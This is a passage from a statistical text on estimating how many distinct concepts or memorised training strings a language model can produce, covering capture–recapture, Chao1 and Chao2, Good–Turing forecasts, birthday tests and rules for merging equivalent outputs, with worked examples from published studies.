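
If eight theorems each appear once in every list of twenty, they make up 40% of the items. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini reach or exceed that share, so they gave nearly the same core list every time. DeepSeek named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times. Mistral produced eight times as many different items as DeepSeek from about 3% as many valid answers.

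Some of the smaller models' variety may come from weak verification. The check establishes that a page with the right name exists, but not that the model knows anything about the theorem. Mistral's eight most common valid items include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem". A model that combines mathematicians' names almost at random could also occasionally name a real theorem by chance. Each such theorem would probably be a singleton, and each singleton raises the estimated total by about seven to nine.

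Repeats within an answer also affect the counts. ChatGPT-3.5 mentioned the Pythagorean theorem 32,631 times in 30,000 answers, so the count must include more than one mention from some answers. A rare theorem that appears twice in one answer and nowhere else would count as a doubleton. With $k = 8$ and $t = 100$, it would lower the estimated total by about 25, instead of raising it by about 9 as a singleton would.

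A model's rank for variety can also change with the prompt. Claude described more distinct applications than any other model, 696 in 1,000 answers, but its dream jobs were among the least varied. The low theorem total therefore reflects how Claude responds to one request for a list, and it is weak evidence of how many theorems Claude could recognize, state or use if asked about them by name.

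## Overlap between separate runs: capture–recapture

KnowSum pools a model's answers and counts how often each concept occurs. *Capture–recapture* keeps the runs separate and uses the number of concepts they share. If two runs produce nearly the same concepts, the sampler probably has few others, and if they share almost none, it probably has many. The approach suits models that answer in lists, because it only requires knowing which concepts appeared in each run. Its simplest form underestimates the total when some concepts are much more likely than others, and overestimates it when the merging rule fails to match different names for the same concept.

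### A total from two runs

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators* describes stream surveys in which they catch and mark some fish one day, catch fish again the next, and count how many in the second catch are marked. If a tenth of them are, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population.

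For a language model, suppose the first run produces $a$ different concepts, the second produces $b$, and $m$ concepts appear in both. If the sampler has $N$ concepts, the first run found a share $a/N$ of them. If every concept has the same chance of appearing in the second run, whether or not it appeared in the first, then about the same share of the second run's concepts should be ones the first run found. So $m/b \approx a/N$, which gives the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*:

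$$\hat N = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

If the invented sample of 1,000 draws were randomly split in half, each half would contain on average about 150 of the 200 concepts, and about 100 would appear in both. The capture–recapture estimate would then be $150 \times 150/100 = 225$ concepts, well below the minimum of 307 from Chao1.

The formula is unstable when the overlap is small, and it has no finite value when $m$ is zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

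$$\hat N_{\text{Chapman}} = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1} - 1.$$

If the assumptions hold and $a+b$ is at least $N$, this estimate is correct on average. (*Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* omits the final 1, which changes the estimate by one concept.) The estimate is again about 225 for the two halves of the invented sample. If two runs of 150 concepts shared only one, Lincoln–Petersen would give 22,500 and Chapman about 11,400, so neither figure would be very reliable.

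The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a 95% interval of about 210 to 239 for the invented sample. This interval accounts for chance variation in the overlap but not for error from a false assumption, and it excludes 307.

### Which way the errors go

The estimate requires a closed population, meaning both runs sample the same set of concepts. The runs must also be independent, all concepts must be equally likely to appear in a run, and the merging rule must match concepts correctly. *On the Challenge of Interpreting Census Data*, a study of an endangered pinniped, states the matching condition as "no marks are lost". For concepts, a mark is lost when the second run gives a concept from the first run a new name that the merging rule does not match to the earlier one.

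The next table shows what some failures would do to two runs of 150 concepts that should have shared 100:

| Failure | Shared concepts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 225 |
| An update to the model replaces 20 of the shared concepts with others | 80 | 281 |
| The second run repeats the first run's random choices exactly | 150 | 150 |
| The second prompt lists the first run's concepts and asks for different ones, and 10 still recur | 10 | 2,250 |
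| The merging rule misses 10 of the shared concepts | 90 | 250 |
| The merging rule equates 10 concepts in one run with 10 different ones in the other | 110 | 205 |

Changing the sampler between runs can push the estimate above the number of concepts the two versions can produce together. Suppose two prompts can each produce 300 equally likely concepts, 200 of them shared. Together they can produce 400 concepts, but comparing one run from each gives an estimate of about 450. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which counts short prompt fragments that improve a model's performance, shows how much the population depends on the sampler. For the same question-answering task, it estimated 337 fragments when a small model proposed them and 1,061 when a more capable model did.

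*Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, shows how the other conditions can fail when counting people. Some children probably entered or left the area between the two counts, and the matching program probably missed some children who appeared in both. Both would inflate the estimate. But the outreach workers doing the counts tended to go to places they already knew, probably much the same ones each time, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

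Unequal probabilities have the same effect as the counters' habits. Both runs contain the sampler's favourite concepts, so the overlap is larger than it would be if all concepts were equally likely. If concept $i$ appears in a run with probability $\pi_i$, two runs of the same kind each contain $\sum_i \pi_i$ concepts on average and share $\sum_i \pi_i^2$. Using these averages in the formula gives

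$$\frac{(\sum_i \pi_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2} = \frac{N}{1+c^2},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the $\pi_i$ divided by their mean. For $c = 0.6$, the estimate is about 26% too low. *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation* found variation of about this size among individual animals in most of its sampling periods. In the first two periods, every method but one, including Lincoln–Petersen, gave a total below the reference count. For language models the variation can be far greater, because many concepts may each have a tiny chance of appearing.

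The bias arises because both runs favour the same concepts. If the probabilities in the second run were uncorrelated with those in the first, the estimate would be about right even if both varied widely. Two runs of one sampler can't meet this condition.

### When each answer is a list

The unit of sampling should be the whole answer rather than the item. As the first section noted, the items in one list are not independent draws, because each answer is in effect a sample without replacement. If a single answer lists twenty different theorems, every theorem is a singleton, so treating the items as draws gives an estimated coverage of zero. But the lack of repeats may only show that the model followed the instruction to list different theorems.

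Böhme makes the same distinction for software tests. A test yields one species if the species are paths through the program, but many if they are lines of code. For the second case, he uses the *Bernoulli product model*, in which each species has its own probability of appearing in a test. In the same model for lists, concept $i$ appears in an answer with probability $\pi_i$, and these probabilities add up to the average list length instead of 1.

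Let $R$ be the number of answers, $Q_1$ the number of concepts that appear in exactly one answer and $Q_2$ the number that appear in exactly two. A concept mentioned three times in one answer and nowhere else counts towards $Q_1$. The counterpart of Chao1 for such data is *Chao2*:

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{obs} + \frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

The earlier proof for Chao1 also works when answers replace draws, because it doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1. Chao2 is therefore also a lower bound, apart from random error, when probabilities are unequal. With two runs, Chao2 equals $\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2/m$, which is the same as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate when $a = b$. More answers usually raise the bound, because $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ then depend more on rare concepts.

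Counting by answer can noticeably change the estimate. Suppose the 1,000 mentions in the invented sample came from 50 answers of twenty items each. If no concept appeared twice in one answer, Chao2 would give about 305. If six of the thirty concepts mentioned twice had both mentions in the same answer, $Q_1$ would be 86 and $Q_2$ would be 24, and the estimate would rise to about 351.

The Good–Turing argument also applies here. Each of $R+1$ answers is equally likely to come last, so $Q_1/R$ estimates the number of new concepts in the next answer. If 80 concepts each appeared in only one of 50 answers, the next list of twenty should contain about 1.6 new concepts.

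Researchers have long treated human lists in this way. *Ethno-ornithology and conservation of wild birds in the semi-arid Caatinga* applies Chao2 to birds that people in northeastern Brazil named in interviews, with one row of data per person. *Fauna used by rural communities surrounding the protected area* does the same for other animals and states the rule as "one interview = one sample". In *Knowing when to stop*, Hajič and Moss (2025) used the same approach for medieval chant, with each manuscript as one sample. They reasoned that if a church used a chant twice, that was no extra reason to expect it in other churches. In 241 manuscripts they counted 25,805 different chants for the Divine Office, the daily cycle of prayer. They estimated that at least 20,661 more were missing, so the catalogue contained at most 56% of the total.

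Trushkowsky and colleagues studied what happens when contributors' lists differ greatly in length. In their experiments, a few enthusiastic workers, called "streakers", supplied most of the answers. Because workers rarely repeated themselves, a streaker could add many singletons quickly and push the estimate too high. In simulations, the effect was small with more than nine or ten workers. For real data, the team capped the number of singletons each worker could contribute, based on the average for the ten most active workers. The cap removed most of the overestimate in tests where workers named United Nations member countries. The same problem would arise if a researcher combined one model answer of 500 items with a few answers of 20.

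The precision also depends on the number of answers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* drew its fragments in three runs of sixty. Treating all 180 as independent gave the figure of 337, but leaving out one run at a time gave totals from 159 to 498. Randomly resampling whole runs gave a lower limit of 23. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times and so has no singletons. This limit therefore mainly shows that three runs are too few.

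### Product ideas from GPT-4

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, made an early attempt to estimate how many ideas a language model could produce. They asked GPT-4 for physical products that would appeal to American college students and cost less than about $50. Each session produced about 1,200 ideas in batches of thirty, with all earlier ideas still in the model's context (the text it reads before continuing). They ran five sessions with a plain prompt and five with a prompt that told the model to list short titles, then make the ideas bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions.

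To find repeats, Meincke and colleagues converted each idea into a vector and compared it with all earlier ones by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They counted a similarity of 0.8 or more as a repeat. Two clothing repair kits scored 0.82, so they counted as one idea. Two seat cushions scored 0.74 and counted as separate ideas, although the paper describes the cushions as almost identical. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds would give other results.

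The method has the same logic as capture–recapture but looks for repeats within one session. The appendix gives the formula

$$u = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1-e^{-\alpha n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of ideas generated, $u$ is the number of different ones and $1/\alpha$ is the estimated total. (The appendix writes $a$ for $\alpha$ and $N$ for $n$.) To see where it comes from, suppose there are $1/\alpha$ equally likely ideas. Each is absent from $n$ independent draws with a probability of about $e^{-\alpha n}$, so the expected number that appear is the total multiplied by $1-e^{-\alpha n}$.

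With the plain prompt, 13.8% of ideas were repeats and the estimated total was about 3,700, compared with 11.7% and about 4,700 for the step-by-step prompt. For sessions of exactly 1,200 ideas, the formula gives about 3,940 and 4,720, so the plain sessions were probably a little shorter. The gap between the two estimates comes from a difference of only about 25 repeats per session.

The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is clearly wrong. Meincke and colleagues also examined about 1,200 ideas from many separate sessions, which used various prompts and mostly an earlier version of GPT-4. A collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times, and a bedside caddy appeared 25 times. If there were 3,700 equally likely ideas, each would appear on average about once in every three collections of that size.

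When probabilities are unequal, the formula underestimates the total. Trushkowsky and colleagues tested it on their crowd data and found that it did fairly well for the fifty US states but fell well short of the 192 countries then in the United Nations. For the invented sample of 1,000 draws and 200 concepts, the formula gives a total of 201, which implies that only one concept is missing, even though 80 appeared just once. The estimate is this low because the formula uses the length of the catalogue and ignores how often each concept appeared.

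Keeping earlier ideas in the context has the opposite effect. A model that can read its previous ideas can avoid them, and the step-by-step prompt included an instruction that no two should be the same. If the model avoided repeats perfectly, $u$ would equal $n$ and the estimated total would be infinite, however few ideas the model could produce in fresh sessions. Part of the increase from 3,700 to 4,700 may therefore come from the model avoiding repeats better. The two errors work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so the published totals could be too high or too low.

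Comparing the separate sessions would avoid the second error, because no session had access to another's ideas. A plain session contained roughly 1,030 different ideas. If 3,700 equally likely ideas were available, two such sessions would share about 290. A larger overlap would show that GPT-4 tended to produce the same ideas in different sessions. Chao2 could estimate the minimum number of available ideas from all five sessions.

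### Repeated knowledge crawls

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) provides data from many complete runs of *knowledge crawling*, in which a program prompts a model for all the facts it can give about one starting entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi. The model outputs the facts as *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The model then identifies which objects are named entities relevant to the topic, the program prompts it about each of those, and the process repeats until no new entities remain.

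Researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. All thirty crawls ended, and those on Babylon took about three hours and found 1,669.5 entities on average. Crawls in Italian, German and French were still running when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours, as were crawls with three other models. The entity counts from these unfinished crawls depend mainly on when they were stopped. The Italian, German and French crawls kept producing slightly different names for the same things, such as "Elam's government" and then "Elam's government during the Babylonian period" in Italian. Among the other models, Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities when it was stopped, and Teuken 7B kept adding the same syllable to a name, which created a new entity each time.

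Whether a crawl ends also depends on factors other than language. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) later ran Babylon crawls in German and Italian with Llama 3.3 70B, and these finished both with and without a step that merges different names during the crawl. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in the 2025 experiments, reached a six-hour limit with and without this step.

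Even a crawl that finishes is not a random sample of what the model knows. An entity can only appear if an earlier answer mentions it, so omitting one entity can also exclude those it would have led to. Giordano and Razniewski looked at twenty entities that appeared in their first Babylon run but not in the second. Ten were missing because the second run never reached the entities that had led to them. Two of the ten runs produced the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a mythical creature, and the other eight produced none. The temperature was zero, so the differences between runs did not come from deliberate random choices. Raising it to 1 or starting from other entities hardly changed the overlap.

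If each whole crawl counts as one answer, capture–recapture can still work when entities are linked in this way. The estimated total then covers only the entities this crawling procedure can reach. It excludes any entity that the model could describe if asked but that no chain of answers leads to.

Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap between pairs of runs in two ways. The *Jaccard similarity*, $J$, is the number of entities with identical names in both runs divided by the number in either. For two runs of equal size $a$, Lincoln–Petersen becomes $a(1+J)/(2J)$. They also calculated the percentage of entities in one run with a close match in meaning in the other, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Dividing $a$ by this share gives another total. The totals below are illustrative calculations from the published averages, not results that Giordano and Razniewski report:

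| Topic | Entities per run | Jaccard similarity | Total from exact names | Matches in meaning | Total from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,669.5 | 0.33 | 3,360 | 58.3% | 2,860 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163.1 | 0.41 | 280 | 61.3% | 266 |
| DAX 40 | 273.7 | 0.51 | 405 | 69.0% | 397 |

Matching entities by exact name understates the overlap between runs. Of the twenty entities that the second Babylon run seemed to lack, five were present under slightly different names. If every entity had two equally common names and each run used one of them at random, exact matching would find only half of the shared entities, and the estimated total would double. In Giordano and colleagues' Babylon crawls with merging, about 1,195 names stood for 662 entities. In a much larger crawl, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models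 at Scale*) reduced 2,316,275 names to 1,592,185 entities. They also found 41,275 names that each referred to more than one entity, which would create false matches and lower the estimated total.

Unequal probabilities affect the Babylon total in the other direction. If there were 3,360 equally likely names and each run found half of them, any three runs would share about 410. Giordano and Razniewski compared three separate groups of three runs and found 689, 564 and 671 shared names, so some entities appear much more reliably than others. The Jaccard similarity was 0.22 for entities absent from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most entries there.

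The published counts of triples show how large the resulting error can be. Giordano and Razniewski list how many triples appeared in at least one of the ten runs, at least two, and so on, which is enough to calculate both a typical two-run estimate and Chao2:

| Topic | Typical Lincoln–Petersen total from two runs | Different triples found in ten runs | Chao2 from ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 32,300 | 53,320 | 111,700 |
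| *The Big Bang Theory* | 2,630 | 4,631 | 9,860 |
| DAX 40 | 3,540 | 5,999 | 10,470 |

For every topic, the two-run estimate is lower than the number of triples found in the ten runs. Chao2 avoids this contradiction because it adds an estimate of the missing triples to the number observed. For Babylon, 32,461 triples appeared in only one run and 8,121 in exactly two, so the estimated number missing is $0.9 \times 32{,}461^2/(2 \times 8{,}121)$, or about 58,400. However, triples match only if their wording is identical, so a fact phrased in two ways counts as two triples. The Chao2 total of 111,700 is therefore an estimated minimum for the number of wordings, and the number of different facts could be much smaller.

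## Unequal probabilities: a check against memorised text

Unequal probabilities make most estimates too low, including the two-run totals for the knowledge crawls. Language model output usually consists of a few very common items and many rare ones, and it is hard to tell from one sample how far the estimated total falls short. The direct check is to draw a far larger sample from the same model, as a 2023 study of memorised training text did for one model. The estimated total was about 3.6 million memorised strings, but a sample 500 times larger contained over 30 million.

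### An estimate that keeps rising

In a *Zipf distribution*, named after the linguist George Zipf, an item's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common item is a tenth as likely as the first. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. Take an invented sampler with 10,000 concepts and Zipf probabilities. Its most common concept has a probability of about 10%, the ten most common together have 30%, and the 5,000 rarest share only 7%. The expected counts for samples of different sizes give these results:

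| Draws | Concepts in the catalogue | Missing mass (Good–Turing) | Catalogue divided by coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 64% | 210 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 41% | 870 | 2,180 |
| 10,000 | 2,810 | 18% | 3,450 | 6,490 |
| 100,000 | 8,560 | 2% | 8,750 | 9,830 |

The missing-mass estimate is about right in every row, but both estimated totals keep rising as the sample grows. Chao1 uses the number of doubletons to estimate how rare the rare concepts are. With 1,000 draws, about 91% of the doubletons come from the 1,000 most common concepts, while more than half of the singletons come from the other 9,000. The formula therefore overestimates how probable individual unseen concepts are, and so underestimates how many there are.

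A researcher with 10,000 draws can detect this problem by applying the estimator to a random 1,000 of them and comparing the result with the estimate from all 10,000. If the two estimates are 2,180 and 6,490, neither is close to the total number of concepts. Estimates that stay stable as the sample grows are less informative. Chao1 settles near 10,000 here because the list of concepts ends abruptly at the 10,000th, and real lists may not end that way.

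*General Type Token Distribution* (2013) simulated samples of 2,000 words from a vocabulary of 1,000. The average error of the Good–Turing estimate of vocabulary size grew as the word probabilities shifted from equal to those given by Zipf's law. The paper's own estimator stayed close to 1,000 on average.

Assuming a long tail can also make an estimate too high. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) tested power-law forecasts on simulated Zipf samples, which favour that method, and found those forecasts accurate at extrapolation factors where smoothed forecasts failed. But for the invented Zipf sampler, the simple power-law formula from the section on further samples forecasts about 20,000 new concepts at $t = 100$ after 1,000 draws, when only about 9,500 remain unseen.

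The same uncertainty arises with real data. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, examined a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species. They constructed communities of 10,000, 100,000 and a million species that would all produce practically the same counts. In each community, the rare species made up 0.5% of the bacteria.

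### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. More generally, if $N$ outputs are equally likely, a sample of roughly $\sqrt N$ will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied this to generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish their images from real ones. They wanted to know whether the generators could produce anything like the full variety of human faces.

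They generated a batch of $s$ images, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through those pairs for duplicates. They repeated this with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contained a duplicate, they took $s^2$ as a rough estimate of the number of possible images.

For two of the generators, about 400 faces were enough for at least an even chance of a duplicate, which suggests 160,000 possible images. A third generator needed about 1,000 faces, which suggests a million. The training set had just over 200,000 photographs. For a generator of small pictures in ten categories, the batch size needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The $s^2$ rule is only approximate even when all images are equally likely, in which case an even chance of a duplicate at $s = 400$ implies about 115,000 images rather than 160,000.

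Unequal probabilities are a more serious problem. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a huge number of others. A batch of 20 has about a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, so the test would give an estimate of around 400 images, however many there are. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, also notes that the birthday calculation assumes equal probabilities.

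Arora and Zhang regard such an uneven distribution as itself a failure of the generator, which is reasonable for their purpose. But they also state a theorem that uses the collision rate to set an upper limit on the number of images that hold nearly all of the probability, and a milder version of their own example contradicts it. Suppose one image has a probability of 1% and a trillion others share the rest equally. About half of all batches of 168 then contain a duplicate, and the theorem's formula gives a limit of about 21,000 images, even though 99% of the probability is spread evenly over the trillion.

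### Pairs measure the common outputs

Two independent draws give the same concept with probability $C = \sum_i p_i^2$, the *collision probability*. If there are $k$ equally likely concepts, $C$ is $1/k$, so for any distribution $1/C$ can be read as an effective number of concepts. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) describes this reading, which is common in ecology. To estimate $C$, a researcher counts the pairs of draws that match and divides by the number of pairs. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) calls this a birthday estimator. In terms of the frequency counts, it is

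$$\hat C = \frac{\sum_r r(r-1) f_r}{n(n-1)}.$$

This estimate is correct on average for independent draws (*Richness Is Not Evenness*, 2026), but quantities calculated from it, such as its logarithm, may not be.

The Zipf sampler has 10,000 concepts, but $C$ is about 0.017, so the effective number is 58. The 58 most common concepts account for a little under half of the draws. Apart from random error, the effective number is the same for 100 draws as for 100,000, whereas Chao1 rises as the sample grows.

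Busa-Fekete and Syed (2025) point out in *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* that the number of draws needed to estimate $C$ to a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many items are possible. This makes $C$ convenient to estimate, but it also means that $C$ contains almost no information about the number of possible items.

Counting all concepts equally and counting matching pairs are two cases of one formula, the *Hill number* of order $\alpha$:

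$$D_\alpha = \left(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The Hill number of order $\alpha$ is the richness at $\alpha = 0$, the exponential of the Shannon entropy at $\alpha = 1$ (taken as a limit), and $1/C$ at $\alpha = 2$, where $C$ is the probability that two independent draws give the same concept. For the Zipf sampler, these values are 10,000, about 740 and about 58. Higher orders are easier to estimate because they give rare concepts less weight. Haegeman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing communities by orders 1 and 2 instead of by richness.

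The first section's invented sample of 1,000 draws shows that the effective number can change greatly while Chao1 stays the same. If the 52 common concepts share their 707 draws evenly, the effective number is about 105. If one of them appears 350 times and the other 51 appear seven times each, it is 8. Chao1 is 307 in both cases.

The birthday argument still gives a probable lower bound on the number of possible outputs, whatever their probabilities, because the effective number can never exceed the number of possible outputs. If $M$ samples contain no duplicates, the number of possible strings is probably at least of the order of $M^2$. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) applies this to small language models trained on artificial grammars. In the experiment, $M^2$ was larger than the number of parameters in the model, which the paper takes as evidence that the model had not simply memorised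 a small set of patterns.

For images and ideas, the estimate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *GAIT* (Gallego, Vani and colleagues, 2020) used a distance threshold instead of human inspection to identify duplicates. For 1,000 points from six clusters, the estimate stayed at six over a range of thresholds. For images of the ten handwritten digits, the estimate showed no clear plateau, and the rule for choosing a threshold gave an estimate of about eight.

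### A forecast and a sample 500 times larger

Memorised text allows a cleaner test, because a program can decide whether two strings are identical. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied nine open models whose training data are public. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had produced one billion tokens. They counted a 50-token string in the output as memorised if it appeared word for word in the training data, unless it was trivial, such as repeated spaces or a list of numbers.

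The team chose a length of 50 tokens to be cautious. The longest overlap they found between recent news articles and older training data, apart from quotations, was 25 tokens, and they doubled it. The unit is a 50-token string, so a memorised passage of 100 tokens contains 51 overlapping units.

Nasr and colleagues explain that capture–recapture would badly undercount these strings because the model produces some far more readily than others. One reason is repetition in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models regenerate duplicated training text much more often, and Nasr and colleagues found the same.

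Nasr and colleagues preferred a *sequential Good–Turing* simulation. It uses smoothed frequency counts to calculate the probability that the next memorised string is new and the probability of each string already seen. It then picks one of these outcomes at random, updates the counts to include it, and repeats. Without the smoothing, the simulation would on average roughly follow the Good–Toulmin series, so it has no extra source of information about the tail. Because the simulation must stop at some point, its result is strictly a forecast for a larger sample, though they present it as a lower bound on the total.

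They compared it with Chao1 and two other richness estimators. All figures are in millions of distinct strings, based on one billion tokens per model; "deduplicated" means that the developers removed repeated documents from the training data:

| Model | Found | Chao1 | Chiu and colleagues | Zelterman | Sequential Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 1.60 | 3.97 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 7.23 |
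| RedPajama 7B | 2.90 | 5.87 | 6.47 | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 2.11 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.44 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 3.56 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.81 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.67 | 4.37 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.84 | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 4.15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.28 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 4.64 | 6.76 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 1.31 | 4.27 | 4.67 | 4.73 | 6.76 |

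For GPT-Neo 6B, the team then generated 500 times more text. The first billion tokens had yielded 591,475 distinct memorised strings, and the larger sample yielded over 30 million. That is more than eight times the sequential Good–Turing estimate and about thirteen times the Chao1 estimate. The total is even higher, because the number of distinct strings was still growing almost linearly after several hundred billion tokens.

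Chao1's estimate of 2.3 million was a valid lower bound, since it is less than 30 million, but a very loose one. Nasr and colleagues prefer the sequential method because its lower bounds are higher. Higher bounds are better only if they are still below the true number, and the larger sample confirmed that they were for GPT-Neo 6B.

The simulation did become accurate with enough data, but for GPT-Neo 6B that took about 500 million memorised examples, counting repeats, and by then there was much less left to forecast. A factor of 500 is also far outside the range that theory supports, which is on the order of the natural logarithm of the sample size. One billion tokens from this model included about 2.2 million memorised ones, which gives a logarithm of about 15.

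### Two models in the wrong order

The estimates also ranked two models incorrectly. In the first billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct memorised strings than GPT-Neo 6B, and all four estimators gave it the higher total. But after about 60 billion tokens, Pythia began to produce fewer new strings, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

This is partly because Pythia produced memorised text more often. About 0.45% of its tokens belonged to memorised strings, against 0.22% for GPT-Neo, so in a billion tokens Pythia had about twice as many chances to produce a new string. Per memorised token, Pythia produced about 0.18 distinct strings and GPT-Neo 0.27. When Nasr and colleagues plotted distinct strings against the amount of memorised text, GPT-Neo was ahead throughout. A comparison between samplers should therefore use equal numbers of draws, not equal amounts of output.

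Even with equal numbers of draws, Chao1 can rank communities in the wrong order. Haegeman and colleagues constructed three artificial communities to show this. One had a twentieth as many species as another, but its Chao1 estimate was almost ten times higher. It had many moderately rare species, which affect the counts of singletons and doubletons, while the richer community had a vast number of species too rare to appear in the sample.

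### Known strings that sampling missed

Estimates from a sample concern what the sampler produces, which can be much less than what the model has memorised. An earlier study had tested GPT-Neo 6B by giving it the beginning of a training passage and checking whether its most likely continuation matched the original. Nasr and colleagues looked for the same passages in their several hundred billion tokens of output:

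| | Model completed it from its true beginning | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the large sample | 1,799 | 618 |
| Did not appear | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Nasr and colleagues report that sampling recovered 35% of the 5,010 passages that the model was already known to have memorised. They consider this surprisingly high for such a simple method, and it is far more than earlier work had suggested. But most of the known passages were missing even from this very large sample. Sampling also found 618 passages that the other test had missed, perhaps because that test accepted only the most likely continuation.

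Treating the two tests as capture and recapture gives an estimate of about 6,700 memorised passages among the 16,647 tested. This is probably too low, because both tests are more likely to detect text with many copies in the training data.

Later work has avoided some of these difficulties by calculating probabilities instead of waiting for strings to appear. With an open model, a researcher can feed in a passage and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) did this for thousands of books and 13 models. Average extraction rates were low, and larger models generally memorised more. Counting every passage with a probability above zero gave a very loose upper bound, because a capable model gives some probability to text it has never seen.

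Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, address this by measuring how probable unseen text can be. They matched books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with books by the same authors published after the training data ended. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if its probability, given the 50 tokens before it, was higher than that of any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works.

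Their results also support the choice of 50 tokens. In a separate test on Wikipedia, another model, OLMo 2 32B, reproduced word for word 7.54% of ten-token continuations from the training data, but also 1.84% of those from articles written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length could therefore be ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

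By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages that had at least a 95% chance of being reproduced word for word within 100,000 queries each, even with the preceding words as the prompt. The probability thresholds for the books ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. At $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of seeing a passage once takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Passages this improbable would not appear even as singletons in any feasible sample, so we could not estimate how many there are from the frequency counts.

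## Ways to decide that two outputs express the same concept

A program can easily check whether two 50-token strings are identical. Concepts are harder to compare, because the same concept can be worded in many ways and a single name can have several meanings. Researchers decide which outputs to merge using rules that range from exact string matching to asking another language model. The better automatic rules agree with human judges in roughly 80% to 95% of the cases tested, and human judges do not always agree with each other. Even with perfect agreement on every pair, the number of concepts can depend on the method used to turn pairwise judgments into groups.

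### Seven merging rules

The usual rules can be ordered from those that merge the fewest outputs to those that merge the most. The order is approximate because a researcher can make several of them stricter or looser by changing a threshold or a prompt.

The strictest rule treats two outputs as the same concept only if they match character for character. It takes almost no computation, but it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different concepts, an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023).

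*Normalisation* removes differences that seldom matter, such as capital letters and punctuation, before looking for identical strings. It takes only slightly more computation than comparing the original strings, but it still misses paraphrases and can miss trivial differences that its designer did not think of. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied model outputs are, shows GPT-4o naming a grey filly "Silver Mist" in one answer and "Silvermist" in another. A program that keeps spaces would count these as two names.

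A program can measure word overlap by dividing the number of words two outputs share by the number of different words in the two together, then merge pairs that score above a threshold. A sample of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, but each comparison is simple arithmetic. This method can miss outputs that express the same concept and merge outputs that contradict each other. "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", a pair from *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), share one word out of four and score 0.25. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation, which only adds "not", share eight words out of nine and score 0.89.

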